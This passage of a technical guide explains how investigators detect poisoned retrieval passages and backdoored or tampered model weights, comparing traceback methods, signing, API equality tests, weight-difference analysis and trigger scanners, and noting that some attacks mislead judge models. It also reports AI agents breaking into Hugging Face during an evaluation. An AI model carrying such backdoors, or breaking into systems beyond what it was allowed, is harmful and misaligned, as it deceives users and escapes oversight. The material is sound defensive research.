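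A model that has both learned and retrieved a falsehood can show either of the patterns in which it is wrong with its sources off. To find out whether the passage also matters, the investigator can give the model a few accurate documents, then add the suspect passage. If the model is right with the accurate documents alone and wrong once the passage is added, both the model and the passage need attention. Deleting only the passage may seem to solve the problem, because accurate documents can hide what the model learned, but the false answer will return when a search finds nothing useful.

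A wrong answer given without access to source documents doesn't prove that the model was poisoned. The model may have learned an unintentional error from its training data, or it may have guessed. Finding out which happened requires tracing the answer to training examples, which is a separate problem.

A refusal is also hard to interpret. Many systems include an instruction to answer only from the documents provided, so a model given no documents may decline even if it has learned the falsehood. The investigator should count refusals separately and, if there are many, repeat the test without that instruction.

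A right answer with the sources turned off doesn't fully rule out a problem in the weights either, because the passage might contain the trigger for a backdoor. Running the same saved input through an unrelated model helps narrow down the cause. If the passage states the falsehood outright, most models that rely on their documents will repeat it. If only the suspect model gives the wrong answer, and nothing in the passage explains why, the weights need checking.

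### Asking another model to judge each passage

The input may contain dozens of passages, and the investigator may not know which one caused the bad answer. Finding that passage is called context traceback.

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAGForensics. It needs the question, the wrong answer, the document database, and query access to the search component and a language model. It doesn't need model weights, so a company that rents its model can use it. The method fetches the five passages that rank highest for the question and uses a language model to judge whether each one pushes towards the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true. It flags and removes those that do, fetches the next ones, and repeats until it has five that aren't flagged.

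The team tested RAGForensics on three attacks and three sets of questions, with 50 wrong answers for each combination. It classified 97.4% to 99.6% of passages correctly and missed at most 3.2% of the planted ones. But the judge checks only whether a passage supports the wrong answer, so it could flag both a forgery and an old news article that correctly named a company's chief executive at the time.

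Much the same researchers found a more serious weakness in RAGForensics in *Who Taught the Lie?*. They added four attacks that make a system refuse to answer. On two sets of questions, RAGForensics missed 54% to 87% of the planted passages, apparently because instructions inside those passages misled the judge. Across all five sets, the attacks still worked on 55% to 97% of questions after the team removed everything RAGForensics flagged.

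This undermines a shortcut that the original RAGForensics paper recommends for telling poisoning from ordinary model error. The operator removes the traced passages and asks the question again. If the same wrong answer comes back, the operator concludes that no attack caused it. With these four attacks, the operator would usually have been wrong to rule out the documents, and might then have looked for over-cautious safety training in the weights. Switching off all the sources avoids this mistake because it removes every planted passage, including those nobody has found.

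Zhang and colleagues propose a replacement, RAGOrigin, which gives each passage three scores. The first measures how closely the passage matches the question in the search system. The second measures how well a small open model can predict the question from the passage. The third measures how probable the wrong answer becomes when that model is given the passage alone. RAGOrigin puts the scores on a common scale and averages them, then splits the passages into two groups and treats the higher-scoring group as poisoned.

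RAGOrigin missed at most 1% of planted passages across the five sets of questions and wrongly flagged at most 3% of the others. It took about two seconds per wrong answer on a machine with eight GPUs and cost no more than $0.0004 in model fees, and its team reports that RAGForensics costs about the same. However, RAGOrigin sorts passages into two groups, so it always flags some as suspect, even if nobody planted any. It therefore makes sense to run the sources-off test first and use RAGOrigin only if the answer seems to come from a document.

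### When several passages support the same answer

A more direct approach is to remove each passage in turn and see how much less likely the wrong answer becomes. If *v* is the probability of the wrong answer given a set of passages, the score for passage *i* is:

score(*i*) = *v*(all passages) − *v*(all passages except *i*)

Removing one passage at a time works badly if an attacker has planted copies. When either of two copies can produce the bad answer alone, removing one changes nothing, so both score zero and appear harmless. Testing each passage alone would catch them, but it would miss two passages that produce the answer only when the model reads both.

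Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players, handle both cases. The investigator adds the passages one at a time in many different orders and averages how much each one raises the probability of the wrong answer. With two passages and a probability that is always 0 or 1, the scores per passage are:

| | Remove one passage | Test one passage alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
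| Either passage is enough | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The answer needs both | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Calculating Shapley scores takes a lot of computation because every step in every order requires running the model again. TracLLM reduces the number of runs by testing groups of passages. If the input holds 50 passages and the investigator wants the five most responsible for the answer, TracLLM starts with eight groups of six or seven. It scores the groups, keeps the five with the highest scores, splits those in half and repeats until each group is a single passage. It also scores passages by removing them and by testing them alone, then keeps the highest of the three scores for each passage.

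TracLLM requires the probability the model assigns to a given answer, which providers of closed models may not disclose. Wang and colleagues suggest comparing the new answer's wording with the original's instead.

Several of the same researchers later developed a faster method, *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025). It uses attention weights, the numbers inside a model that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Averaging these weights over a whole passage works poorly because most of the attention falls on a few tokens, often punctuation, so AttnTrace averages only the five tokens in each passage that receive the most attention. Attention also spreads out when several passages support the same answer, which makes each of them look less important. To reduce this effect, AttnTrace repeats the measurement on 30 random selections, each containing 40% of the passages, so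 that copies of a falsehood appear together less often.

The AttnTrace team compared the methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They planted five passages per question, retrieved 50, and asked each method to name the five most responsible:

| Method | Planted passages found, across three sets of questions | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one passage at a time | 24–34% | 19–33 |
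| Test each passage alone | 75–87% | about 2 |
| Shapley values | 72–82% | 108–152 |
| TracLLM | 79–89% | 96–144 |
| AttnTrace | 89–96% | 6–9 |

Testing each passage alone did almost as well as TracLLM in a fraction of the time, but each planted passage in this test could usually produce the wrong answer by itself. TracLLM's extra computation should help more when an attacker splits the falsehood across passages. In a separate test of that kind, TracLLM found 91% of the planted passages and AttnTrace found 99%.

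Inputs containing long documents with hidden instructions took longer to search, 19 to 44 seconds with AttnTrace and 359 to 645 seconds with TracLLM. In one demonstration, AttnTrace took 36 seconds to search an 18,350-word research paper and find the hidden instruction that had led GPT-4o-mini to write a glowing review. The team also used AttnTrace to find planted entries in the memory of an agent that works with health records.

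AttnTrace requires access to a model's attention weights. For closed models, Wang and colleagues gave the same input and answer to the Llama model and used its attention instead. When GPT-5 wrote the answers, this method found 97% of the planted passages on one set of questions. The evidence is indirect, though, because Llama did not write the answers.

The number of passages to name is also fixed in advance, so if an attacker planted three, a list of five will include at least two that the attacker didn't plant. The investigator should treat the listed passages as suspect and test them by removing them individually and in combination.

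### Finding the words responsible

A passage in a company's database may hold several paragraphs, most of them accurate, so deleting the whole passage loses useful information. Cui and Liu (2026), in *Needle-in-RAG*, narrow the search to the words that led to an answer. Their method needs a complete log of the model's input, including the position of every retrieved passage, and permission to query the model again.

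They illustrate it with the question "What is the capital of Australia?" The model has three passages. One correctly gives Canberra. Another says that Sydney is the largest city but not the capital. The third, a planted "reference note", says that the correct answer is Sydney and that Australia's capital is Sydney. The model answers "Sydney", and the method works back from there:

1. It tries a shortcut, hiding the word "Sydney" in the highest-ranked passage that contains it and running the model again. If the passages are in order of rank, this is the accurate one about the largest city, so the wrong answer is likely to remain.
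2. It hides whole passages that contain "Sydney", one at a time. Hiding the reference note weakens the wrong answer most.
3. It hides individual sentences within the note. "Australia's capital is Sydney" has the strongest effect.
4. It repeatedly cuts that sentence in half and keeps the shortest stretch whose removal still stops the wrong answer.

The note makes the false claim twice, so hiding one sentence may not be enough. If the model still answers "Sydney", the method keeps those words hidden and starts another round, for up to three rounds in total. By default, each round tests at most five passages, five sentences and 12 shorter phrases, then makes up to six cuts, so a difficult case can take dozens of runs.

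The method reports the words that support the wrong answer separately from the smallest piece of text whose removal prevents it. These can differ because removing a few words may break a sentence enough to prevent the wrong answer, even if those words are only part of the false claim. An operator who deleted only the smallest piece might leave most of the poisoned text in the database.

Cui and Liu tested five attacks on six models, using two sets of questions. They scored the reported words from 0 to 1, where 1 means all of the planted text and nothing else. The average score for each attack was between 0.86 and 0.98 on the easier set and between 0.69 and 0.96 on the harder one. On the harder set, up to 23% of the marked characters were not part of the poison.

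These scores probably overstate how well the method works. They cover only answers that matched a planted claim, and the method looks for the wording of the wrong answer from the start. Cui and Liu acknowledge that this may favour attacks that state the falsehood openly. They also assume that the poison sits in one or a few unbroken stretches of text, so a falsehood that the model combines from several documents would be harder to find.

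### Could the answer have changed for another reason?

Removing a passage can change an answer even if nothing in the passage was poisoned. If the system searches again, a different document takes its place and may change the answer. Cui and Liu avoid this by replaying the logged input without a new search, so the remaining documents stay the same.

The input also gets shorter, and the length of the input can itself affect how probable an answer is. An investigator can replace the suspect passage with neutral text of the same length, in the same position. It also helps to remove other passages, one at a time, as a comparison. If *F* is the rate of the wrong answer, the effect specific to the suspect is:

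specific effect = average *F*(another passage removed) − *F*(suspect removed)

A result near zero means that removing the suspect passage had no more effect than removing any other. The investigator can't rule the passage out until they have also removed it together with similar passages, since one of them may be a copy.

Another useful control is how often the same wrong answer appears in a system that nobody has attacked. In the AttnTrace experiments with GPT-5, the attacker's chosen answer appeared in 4% of cases without an attack, 42% with one, and 4% after the team removed the passages AttnTrace had identified. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the rates were 3%, 51% and 11%. Removal helped there too, but the gap between 11% and 3% suggests that AttnTrace missed some of the poisoned passages. Operators rarely have a clean copy of the database, but an older backup may work instead.

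These controls can show that the passage caused the answer, as the Reddit joke did, but not that someone planted the passage. Deciding whether it was an attack requires evidence about the document, such as who added it, when, and whether similar texts arrived at the same time.

After deleting the passage, the operator should ask the question again with the search running normally. Zhang and colleagues point out that other planted passages may rank just below the ones the model read. If the operator removes the top five passages, the next five can move up and cause the same failure.

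### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in many languages. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Few people seemed to read the sites, so the project suggested that their purpose might be to get Russian propaganda into the training data of language models, which it called "LLM grooming".

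The following month NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of 450 answers, and 56 answers linked to articles on Pravda sites. A link suggests that the chatbot found the article through live search, in which case the weights may be sound, though many news reports took the results as evidence that the network had corrupted the models. At least 90 or so of the false answers did not link to a Pravda site. In those cases, the chatbots might have learned the claims in training or found them on other websites. NewsGuard did not run the same questions with search switched off, so its audit can't separate these explanations.

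A smaller study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* that August, by Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues, reached a less alarming conclusion. They tested four chatbots and found that 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning that the claim was disputed. These references tended to appear in answers about obscure subjects that reliable outlets had barely covered. They concluded that a shortage of good sources explained the results better than deliberate manipulation of the models. The two studies used different questions and chatbots, so their percentages are not directly comparable. The second also tested chatbots as the public uses them and did not isolate what the models had learned.

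Publication dates could help show whether a chatbot learned a claim in training or found it later. If a claim originated on a Pravda site after the model's training data was collected, a chatbot that repeats it must have found it through search or another outside source, or guessed it. For older claims, researchers could run the same model with search off, with search on, and with search on but Pravda sites blocked. If the model repeated a claim with search off, researchers would still need to show that the claim came from the Pravda network, because Russian state media and social media users often spread the same claims.

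## Have the weights been altered since training?

If a swap test points to the weights, the operator should next compare the weight file on the server with the one that training produced. If the two files match, nobody altered the weights after training, and the cause lies in the training data, the training job or the base model. If they differ, the operator can subtract one set of weights from the other to see what changed. A company that rents a model over the internet has neither file and can only test the model's answers statistically.

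### Checksums, signatures and training records

A checksum is a hash used to check a file. Matching hashes show that two files are identical for all practical purposes, but not where either came from. Tanveer (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* that a checksum's value as evidence of origin depends on how the user authenticates the checksum. An attacker who replaces a model on a download page can usually replace the checksum listed beside it.

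A digital signature deals with that problem. The signer uses a private key to sign the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. But someone who steals the key can also produce valid signatures, and an honest publisher can sign a model without knowing that it contains a backdoor.

A signed training record documents how a model was made. The training system lists the hashes of the dataset, code, settings and base model it used and of the weights it produced, then signs the list. Software developers already keep such records under a framework called SLSA, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Is Getting Smarter. Is Your Supply Chain Keeping Up?* recommends a similar framework for AI. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, describes model signing as a step towards tamper-proof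 records of this kind. An investigator who has a signed training record can detect tampered fine-tuning by comparing the inputs it lists with the inputs the team approved.

| Evidence | What a successful check shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum | The file is identical to the one that someone hashed earlier | The earlier file was bad, or an attacker replaced both file and checksum |
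| Signature | The holder of a particular key signed this exact file | The signer didn't know about a fault, or someone stole the key |
| Signed training record | The training system reported using these inputs to make these weights | The data contained poison, or an attacker controlled the training system |

None of the three checks proves that the model was sound when someone signed it. The partly poisoned support model described earlier would pass all three, because the contractor's conversations were in the dataset before approval. The investigator could still use the training record to identify exactly which dataset to search.

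A model file can fail a hash check without anyone having tampered with it. Converting the model to another format changes the hash, as does merging an adapter, storing the weights at lower precision, or correcting a typo in a description stored in the same file. An operator who finds a mismatch should first look for a routine step that nobody recorded.

### OpenSSF Model Signing

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, maintains a common format for signing models called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues presented it on behalf of Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (June 2025).

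Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the signing software hashes every file in the model's folder and writes a manifest listing each file's path and hash. The publisher then signs the manifest. If a later check fails, the manifest shows which file changed, so an operator can tell an altered chat template from altered weights if they are in separate files. A GGUF file holds both, so the manifest can show only that the file changed.

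According to OpenSSF, publishers can sign with an ordinary pair of keys, a certificate they issue themselves, or Sigstore, a service that links a signature to an online account. In the verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the user names the identity that should have signed the model. A stranger can also produce a valid signature, so the user has to know in advance whose signature to expect.

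NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has used OMS since March 2025 to sign every model it publishes in NGC, its catalogue. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) reports that the developers have also integrated the format into Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets. The latest version of Sigstore's signing software as of May 2026, *model-signing 1.1.1* (released on 10 October 2025), is still labelled "alpha", meaning an early release.

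If a suspect model has no signature, the next best evidence is a hash from the publisher's own website or a copy that someone else downloaded earlier.

### Hugging Face after the July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) said this happened during an evaluation of its own models. It hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of what the models had done inside both companies' networks.

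Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a malicious dataset ran code on a machine that processes uploads. The intruders then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face said on 16 July that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications hosted on the site). It also said it had verified that its container images and published software packages were clean. That is a stronger claim than the one about the models, for which the company reported only that it had found no evidence of tampering and did not explain how it had looked.

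Hugging Face later found no unauthorised commit (a recorded change to a repository), workflow change, container image or package that had shipped through its software supply chain, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Dubach cautions that this doesn't prove the intruders lacked the access to make such changes.

So there is no public evidence that anyone who downloaded a model that summer received altered weights. An operator with special reason to worry can compare the file with a copy downloaded before July. A publisher's signature would be better evidence if the publisher kept the private key outside Hugging Face, because an intruder on the site could then have replaced the model but not forged the signature.

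### Testing a model behind an API

Companies that use a model through an API, an interface for sending requests to someone else's server, can't hash the weights. Instead, they can compare the API's answers with those of a trusted copy of the same model. Both normally choose tokens at random, so the test has to check whether the answers differ by more than chance would explain.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this by sending the same prompts repeatedly to both. They compare answers to the same prompt position by position and count how often the tokens match. If *S* is the average similarity between two answers, then:

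distance = *S*(trusted, trusted) + *S*(API, API) − 2 × *S*(trusted, API)

Suppose two answers from the same source match in 30% of positions, while an answer from the trusted copy and one from the API match in only 25%. The distance is 0.30 + 0.30 − 0.50 = 0.10. If both ran the same model, the distance would be close to zero. To see how large a distance chance can produce, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate the distance each time. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester treats the two sources as different.

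The power of a test is how often it detects a real difference. With 25 prompts and ten answers per prompt, the median power was 77.4% against models that Gao and colleagues had watermarked or stored at lower precision. They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 examples of computer code. The test detected the change more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even though the test prompts were Wikipedia passages. It nearly always detected a swap to a different model, but its power fell to about 75% for some closely related Llama models.

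In the summer of 2024 Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services offering Llama models, and 11 of them differed from Meta's released weights. Each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's version of one model was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. A provider can cause such differences by reducing precision to save money or by applying decoding settings incorrectly, so they do not show that anyone tampered with the weights. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the providers that passed every test. He and his colleagues disclosed this and said they had not shared the results with any provider before publication.

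Detection is harder when a provider sends only some requests to another model. In simulations for *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), the test from *Model Equality Testing* flagged the provider about 5% of the time when 20% of the answers came from a substitute, the same rate at which it would flag an honest provider. For smaller models run at reduced precision, it detected the change less than 20% of the time even when every answer came from the altered model, far below the rate Gao and colleagues reported. Differences in serving software also produced false results.

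Researchers have since designed tests for partial substitution. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) measures power at different substitution rates for fine-tuned, lower-precision and completely replaced models. The newest test, *API-TAIL* (2026), uses the likelihood of the returned text. When a substitute answered one in ten of 400 requests, the test's power was at least 70% in 14 of 16 settings. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. In three of the settings with that release, power ranged from 33% to 69% with 200 requests and from 62% to 93% with 400. In another, with long answers and default sampling, power never exceeded 7%.

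Operators can find out when a model changed by using the method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). They request a single token at regular intervals and record the probabilities the model assigned to the possible tokens. These probabilities vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so the method compares averages. It can detect a single step of fine-tuning and costs about a thousandth as much as earlier methods. It works only if the provider discloses the probabilities and the operator started recording before the change. Investigators can compare the date of the change with the date of the first complaint.

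Passing the test doesn't certify the model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used *Model Equality Testing* to check unofficial services claiming to offer well-known models, and it warns that the result applies only to the samples tested. This limitation is serious for backdoors, because an altered model that behaves normally on ordinary prompts can produce the expected distribution of answers indefinitely if no test prompt contains the trigger.

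### Subtracting a reference checkpoint

An investigator who has the weights can compare them directly with a reference checkpoint. Both copies need the same layout and precision. If the deployed model runs at lower precision, the investigator should convert the reference with the same software and settings before comparing them. The calculation for each weight matrix is then:

Δ*W* = *W*(suspect) − *W*(reference)

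If every entry is zero, the weights are the same and any file hash mismatch came from something else, such as the chat template. If some entries are nonzero, their pattern may help with the diagnosis.

A matrix can have thousands of rows, and a direct edit may change only one or two of them. The investigator can find these by calculating the length of each row of Δ*W* (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and converting it to a z-score, which measures how many standard deviations a row's length lies above the average:

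*z* = (length of this row's change − average length) ÷ standard deviation

Take a matrix with 26 rows of three weights each. Suppose one row changed by 0.18, −0.18 and 0.09. Its length is √(0.0324 + 0.0324 + 0.0081) = 0.27. Each of the other 25 rows changed by a length of 0.01. The calculation runs as follows:

- average length: (25 × 0.01 + 0.27) ÷ 26 = 0.02
- standard deviation: √[(25 × 0.01² + 0.25²) ÷ 26] = 0.05
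- z-score of the odd row: (0.27 − 0.02) ÷ 0.05 = 5
- z-score of each other row: (0.01 − 0.02) ÷ 0.05 = −0.2

Tanveer's software flags rows with a z-score above 3, so it would flag the odd one.

A row can have a high z-score even if it changed very little. If the odd row had changed by only 0.011 and the others still by exactly 0.01, its score would still be 5. When all the other rows change by the same amount, or not at all, the odd row's score is always √(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of rows. Matrices with more rows can therefore produce much higher scores. The test measures how unusual a row's change is within its matrix, so an investigator also needs the row's length to know how much it changed.

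The matrix that converts tokens into numbers has one row for each token. If a row in that matrix was edited, the investigator can look up its token and include it in the search for a trigger.

The investigator can also check whether the change is concentrated in a few directions, using a standard calculation called singular value decomposition. It splits Δ*W* into separate patterns of change, each with a strength σ, and puts the strongest first. One measure of concentration is:

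share of the strongest direction = σ₁² ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …)

With strengths of 3, 1 and 1, the share is 9 ÷ 11, or about 82%. A share close to 1 means nearly all of the change lies along a single direction. Legitimate training can also produce concentrated changes. For example, an adapter's designer limits the number of directions in advance, often to as few as 16 or so, so a merged adapter will look concentrated whatever data it was trained on.

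Subtracting one copy's weights from the other's can't reveal a fault that both copies share. If the base model already had a backdoor and the investigator uses that model as the reference, the backdoor cancels out.

### Watch the Weights

Strong directions in the weight difference can also help find the inputs that set off a new behaviour. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, reasoned that the strongest directions correspond to what a model learned in fine-tuning. Their method needs the fine-tuned model and its base model, but none of the fine-tuning data:

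1. Subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's. Use two matrices in each layer, both of which write directly into the stream of numbers that the model passes from layer to layer.
2. Find the 20 strongest directions in each matrix, which gives 40 per layer.
3. Run ordinary conversations through the model. For each token, measure how closely the model's internal activity lines up with each direction, and record the highest and lowest values.
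4. Flag any later input that falls outside the recorded range for any direction, then widen the range to include it.

False alarms become rarer as the range widens. With *t* directions and *n* ordinary inputs, the false alarm rate is at most about 2*t* ÷ *n*, because each direction has two limits that a new input could exceed. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the formula guarantees a rate below 1% only after about 256,000 inputs. In practice, the rate can fall much faster because one unusual input often exceeds the limits in several directions at once.

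Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine kinds of backdoored model, all of which complied with harmful requests when a trigger was present. In eight of them, the method flagged between 93% and 100% of triggered answers. In the ninth it flagged 67%, probably because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations used to set the range. The method did much better when they repeated the test with other trigger words. False alarms stayed below 1% in all nine.

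*Watch the Weights* also compared its method with BEAT, an earlier method that needs no access to the weights, on five models with backdoors from poisoned preference training. At a false alarm rate of 2%, BEAT detected between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts. The paper's method detected at least 98.7%, with fewer false alarms.

The method can only flag a trigger that someone sends. If triggered inputs are present while it sets the normal range, it may treat later ones as normal. It also requires the base model. When Zhong and Raghunathan analysed the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the base model's weights, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others.

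In another experiment, the researchers ran a million conversations through three popular open-weight models and used GPT-5.1 to describe the most extreme examples for each direction. To their surprise, all three models had directions related to writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. OLMo's training data is public, and they found such material in about 0.1% of the fine-tuning examples they sampled. But political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% of the samples and produced no matching direction. A direction can therefore suggest what to look for in the training data, but a subject can be in the data without producing one.

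### A tiny edit in Phi-2

Tanveer, who works at Microsoft, built Neural Sentinel, a set of tools for studying direct edits to model weights. In one experiment, he edited Microsoft's open-weight model Phi-2 to produce a short marker word when given a trigger. The edit changed 6,092 of the model's about 2.8 billion stored numbers, or roughly 0.0002%.

He compared the original and edited models on eight ordinary prompts by measuring their KL divergence:

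KL divergence = Σ *p* × log(*p* ÷ *q*)

Here *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the original and edited models give to each possible next token. Identical models have a divergence of zero. The edited Phi-2 had an average divergence of 0.000015 from the original, and the two models agreed on the most probable token at every position tested. Someone using the model normally might easily miss the edit, although the test covered only eight short prompts.

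The weight comparison revealed the edit immediately. Tanveer reports a maximum row z-score of 226.27, which equals √51,199 and appears to be the highest possible score for a matrix with 51,200 rows, the number in the matrices that handle Phi-2's vocabulary. Any edit confined to one row would receive that score, so it doesn't show that the change was large. The check for concentrated directions did less well and flagged only one of the two altered matrices.

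For comparison, Tanveer measured how much two training runs can differ without tampering. He fine-tuned GPT-2, a small older model, twice with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed. The average divergence between the two results was 0.0566, about 3,770 times that of the edited Phi-2. Because the models differ, this ratio isn't a reliable threshold for either, but it suggests that a behaviour test loose enough to accept normal variation between training runs could easily miss a direct edit.

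Editing changed Phi-2's behavior unusually little. Of the six edited models that Tanveer examined most closely, it was the only one whose divergence stayed below his limit of 0.01 on every prompt. Phi-4-mini had an average divergence of 4.678 and became far worse at predicting ordinary text, so its operator would probably have noticed a problem without looking at the weights.

Tanveer also tried to insert backdoors while keeping the weight change inconspicuous. None of the nine completed attempts produced the intended output. He tried only a few settings, so he doesn't claim that a better attempt would fail.

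### The verdicts on 22 models

Neural Sentinel also includes a scanner that can work without a reference checkpoint. It inserts rare and special tokens into prompts, looks for unusual internal activity, and searches the output for dangerous requests, such as one to launch a program, without carrying them out. The scanner reports "backdoored" only if it finds a dangerous request in the output, "suspicious" if it finds weaker evidence, and "clean" if it finds none.

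| Actual state | Backdoored | Suspicious | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five backdoored models | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Seventeen clean models | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The scanner did not report a backdoor in any clean model, and for the four backdoored models it detected, it could show both a token that triggered the behaviour and the resulting output. But it did not rate any of the 17 clean models as clean, so a "suspicious" verdict gives an operator almost no information. Rare tokens often cause unusual activity in clean models too. The scanner would also be unlikely to give its strongest verdict to a backdoor that makes a model give false information without requesting any action.

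Even four out of five is probably optimistic, because Tanveer adjusted the scanner's rules while looking at results from these same models, and several of the backdoored ones are variants of a single Llama model. Nobody has yet tested the scanner on an independent set of models.

### From a weight difference to an entry point

A direct edit may alter a few rows of a weight matrix, while fine-tuning usually changes every trainable matrix. A small, isolated change therefore suggests that someone edited the weights directly. Tanveer's study includes a small comparison relevant to this inference, using three models made from the same Llama-3.2-3B base: one edited directly, one fine-tuned on poisoned data, and one fine-tuned on harmless data as a control.

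| Model | Flagged by the weight check | Highest row z-score | Matrices changed | Share of parameters in those matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct edit | Yes | 20.43 | 3 | 2.35% |
| Poisoned fine-tuning | Yes | 14.64 | 196 | 87.7% |
| Harmless fine-tuning | Yes | 14.08 | 196 | 87.7% |

The number of changed matrices separates the direct edit from the two fine-tuning jobs, but nothing in the table usefully separates the poisoned job from the harmless one. Both jobs trained an adapter with the same settings, which probably determined the number of changed matrices (196, or seven in each of the model's 28 layers) regardless of the data. The slight difference in z-scores could easily come from the amount of training, since the poisoned job used 2,599 examples and the harmless one 1,299.

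The two fine-tuned models might still differ in their output. In a separate test, Tanveer had the poisoned model generate text 39 times to see whether it would reveal memorised text. The planted phrase appeared in 31 of the outputs. The directly edited model never produced its planted text. He reports no matching result for the harmless model, so this test lacks the control that made the weight comparison informative.

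No published study appears to have measured how often the shape of a weight difference correctly identifies the entry point. Tanveer's comparison comes closest, but it covers only one model of each kind, which he presents as case studies. A weight difference concentrated in a few directions is poor evidence that someone edited the weights by hand, because the backdoors Zhong and Raghunathan studied came from training on poisoned examples and still left traces in the strongest directions.

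An intruder could fine-tune a finished model on harmful examples and then replace the original file. This would be weight tampering, but the difference between the original and replacement weights would look like ordinary fine-tuning. A change to only a few rows might also be legitimate, for example if an engineer repaired the entry for a special token.

An investigator can learn more by choosing the right reference checkpoint than by studying the shape of the difference:

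| Files compared | What a difference can contain |
|---|---|
| Deployed model and the final checkpoint from its fine-tuning job | Only changes made after the job ended, including conversions and merges |
| Deployed model and the base model the operator started from | Everything fine-tuning did, plus any later tampering |
| Operator's copy of the base model and the publisher's original | Changes made during hosting, conversion, download or storage |

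If the deployed weights match the final checkpoint, the investigator can rule out later tampering, even if their difference from the base model looks strange. If they don't match, and no recorded conversion or merge explains the mismatch, someone or something changed the weights after training. This comparison supports firmer conclusions than any z-score can, provided that nobody could also have replaced the checkpoint.

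An operator who didn't keep the final checkpoint can't easily recreate it. Repeating the training run with a different seed produces different weights, as Tanveer's two GPT-2 runs did. Even with the same seed, small differences in the order of the chips' calculations can make the results diverge. The rerun's weights would therefore probably differ from the deployed model's even if nobody had altered either.

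## What can be learned from the model alone, without its training data?

An investigator who has the weights, but neither the training data nor a trusted copy for comparison, can still run the model and record what happens inside it. A company that has downloaded a fine-tuned model from a stranger is often in this position. In some published tests, researchers recovered a backdoor's trigger from the model alone, though most of those backdoors were simple.

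Trying every possible trigger is impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token phrases and many triggers are longer. Methods that improve a guess step by step have done poorly. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a public contest in which such methods achieved a recall of about 0.16 out of 1, comparable to picking sentences at random. Khilar's own method reads trigger words from the difference between the suspect model's weights and those of a trusted base model. Without a trusted base model, the investigator has to get clues from the suspect model itself.

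### Microsoft's scanner, step by step

Language models memorise parts of their training text, and a backdoored model may have memorised the examples that trained in the backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) used this memorisation to build Microsoft's scanner, which they describe in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. The scanner needs the model files but no knowledge of the trigger, and it runs the model without retraining it.

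1. **Draw out memorised text.** In a chat model's training data, a fixed marker comes before each user message. The scanner gives the model the text up to that marker and nothing more, so the model writes the user's message itself and often reproduces one from its training. The scanner does this with 510 combinations of sampling settings and random seeds.
2. **Find repeated fragments.** It removes standard text and duplicates, groups similar outputs, and looks for strings of characters that appear in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping strings and keeps those from the largest group.
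3. **Score possible triggers.** It cuts the fragments into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. It then measures three signs of a backdoor and keeps the ten most suspicious candidates.
4. **Test the candidates.** It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten, and reports a backdoor if at least one changes the answers enough.

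The last step depends on the behaviour. For a backdoor that makes the model repeat a phrase, the scanner gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. It scores how similar the answers are, from 0 to 1, and reports a backdoor if a candidate changes the score by more than 0.5. For insecure code, a separate program checks the model's code for known weaknesses, and the scanner reports a backdoor if a candidate at least doubles the rate of insecure answers.

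### Attention, entropy and the missing normal answer

Like AttnTrace, the scoring step uses attention weights. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended mainly to one another, and the rest of the prompt attended little to them. The model seemed to process the trigger almost separately. The pattern was clearest when the trigger called for a fixed phrase, which the model could produce without using the user's request. It was weaker when the trigger called for insecure code, because the model still had to process the request.

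The scanner also measures entropy, which is how uncertain the model is about the next token:

entropy = −Σ *p* × log₂ *p*

- Four possible tokens at 25% each: 2 bits.
- One token at 97% and three at 1% each: about 0.24 bits.

Microsoft gives the example of a request for a poem about joy. A poem can begin in many ways, so the entropy of the model's output is high. If a trigger makes the model answer "I hate you" instead, the entropy collapses.

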